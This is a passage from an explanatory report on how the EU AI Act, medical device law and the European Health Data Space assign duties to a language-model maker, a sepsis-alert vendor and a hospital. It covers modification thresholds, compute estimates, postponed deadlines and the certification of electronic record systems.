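The EU's AI Act regulates both finished AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. A model that only predicts sepsis is not general-purpose, but it can still be part of a regulated system.

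The EU, unlike the United States, generally treats clinical decision support software as a medical device (European Commission, 2026). The AI Act classes AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if an outside body must assess the device, as is normally the case for a sepsis alert. If a vendor builds the alert on another company's language model, three organisations have duties.

| Organisation | Its role under the Act | Main duties |
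|---|---|---|
| The AI company that trained the language model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| The vendor that builds and sells the alert | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, have the system assessed before sale and monitor it afterwards |
| The hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and report serious incidents |

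The AI company must give the vendor enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, size and design, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The company must keep this information up to date, but the Act does not specify how much notice the vendor must get before an update. Makers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, though a vendor can download and test an open-source model.

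For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. This gives the vendor more to rely on than ONC's rule did, which placed no duties on the AI company. But the vendor still has to show that its alert can detect sepsis, and the AI company has no such duty for its model.

### When a change creates new duties

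Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count, so European manufacturers have something similar to the FDA's change control plans.

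A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. This happens if it does any of the following:

- sells the system under its own name
- makes a substantial modification
- gives a lower-risk AI system a new, high-risk purpose

A health-record vendor that puts its brand on a specialist company's sepsis alert generally takes over the provider's duties. A hospital could also take them over by retraining the alert in a way the original provider had not planned. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system.

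Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's model becomes responsible for the result, which answers a question ONC left open. A hospital that only wanted better alerts for its own patients might have to produce the documentation required of a software manufacturer, and many would probably decide not to retrain the model. A vendor can prevent this by including local training in its original assessment.

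### The one-third threshold

The European Commission mainly measures a modification to a general-purpose model by the computing power it uses. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

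A common rule of thumb gives the computing power for an ordinary training run:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and a hospital group fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, roughly 10,000 discharge summaries of 1,000 tokens each. The run takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 800,000 times higher, so the group would need around eight billion summaries to reach it.

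According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power the original model took uses a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The hospital group's run would be about 8,000 times smaller than even the lower figure.

The Commission intended the threshold to be hard to reach. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should not trigger a provider's duties, and that companies above the threshold mainly have to document their own changes. This spares thousands of small companies from describing models they did not build. But the threshold also exempts short training runs that badly weaken a model's safeguards. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation, calls direct tests of a model's abilities the best measure but accepts that a computing threshold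 could give companies legal certainty for now.

The threshold does not apply to the model's original maker. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the maker develops from the same large training run, including fine-tuned versions, counts as the same model. An AI company can therefore change how its model behaves without legally creating a new model, although it must update its documentation. The vendor of the sepsis alert may still need a new assessment if the change affects the alert's compliance, so the AI company's decision could have larger legal consequences for the vendor than for the company itself.

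### Later dates for high-risk systems

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those on high-risk systems have not started. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the amendments were in force by July 29. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

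The negotiators wanted the technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. This is reasonable, because a vendor cannot easily prove that a sepsis alert is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy, as the dispute over Epic's figures showed. But in the meantime, the company that makes the language model has duties under the Act, while the vendor that uses it to warn nurses about sepsis has to follow only device law and other existing rules.

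The Act also has a grace period, which the amendments clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will generally be exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Vendors of older alerts will therefore have a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

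### Europe's certification of record systems

The closest current counterpart to ONC's repealed rule is part of the European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025. It requires every electronic record system sold in the EU to have one standard component that imports and exports patients' data in a common European format and another that logs who has looked at the data.

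The European Commission's *Certification of EHR systems* describes the process. The manufacturer runs both components through an automated test before sale. It then prepares technical documentation, declares that the system complies, attaches the CE mark used on many European products and enters the system in a public EU database. If the system fails the test, the manufacturer can try again and has to publish only the final, successful report.

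The test is stronger evidence than the self-declaration ONC accepted for its AI criterion, but it covers only the two components. The manufacturer must also make sure the system's other software does not interfere with them. A sepsis feature would break this rule if it corrupted exported records, but not if it missed half of all sepsis cases.

The law also covers AI from outside companies. If the maker of a medical device or a high-risk AI system claims that its product works with the standard components, it must prove that the product meets the requirements for exchanging and logging data. The law's text refers to only one section of those requirements, but Ringholm's *Article 27* reports that the Commission considers this a mistake and expects products to meet all of them. The AI company does not have to use the official testing environment, unlike the manufacturer of a record system.

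The duty applies only if the company claims that its product works with health record systems, so it could avoid the duty by not making the claim. But few hospitals would buy a sepsis alert without that assurance, so most sellers will probably make the claim. The EU thus covers the outside products that ONC's rule left out, but requires different information. A hospital would learn that the alert can exchange data properly, but not what data it was trained on or what its known risks are, which ONC's card would have described. For that information, European hospitals have to rely on device law and, from 2028, the AI Act.

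After an update, a manufacturer has to repeat the assessment only if the change is substantial. The Commission applies three conditions together:

- The update alters the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a different hazard or increases the risk.
- The manufacturer makes the updated product available or someone puts it into service.

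A new sepsis model that caught more cases without adding risk would not need reassessment. A worse model might need it, but the manufacturer would first have to discover that the model was worse.

The Commission has until March 26, 2027 to adopt the detailed specifications. The requirements start in early 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in early 2031 for laboratory results, medical images and discharge reports. EU countries may add their own conditions when they buy record systems or pay for them, so a national health service could ask for accuracy tests much sooner.

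### Overlapping laws and missing information

A European company that sells a sepsis alert may have to comply with device law, the AI Act, the Health Data Space and the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. The Commission holds that each part of a product must follow whichever of these laws applies to it. A large vendor can employ specialists for this, but a small company with a better model may struggle. The Commission has proposed amending device law and the AI Act so that a device containing AI goes through a single assessment.

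A single assessment would save manufacturers from proving the same facts twice, but it would not give them information that only the model's maker has. MedTech Dive reports that a device's developer and the FDA might not know how an outside model works. The EU's documentation duty only partly solves this problem, because a description of a general model's training data cannot show how the model will handle a particular hospital's laboratory results. The manufacturer still has to test the finished alert on patients' records, and its contract with the model's maker has to require notice of updates early enough to repeat the test.
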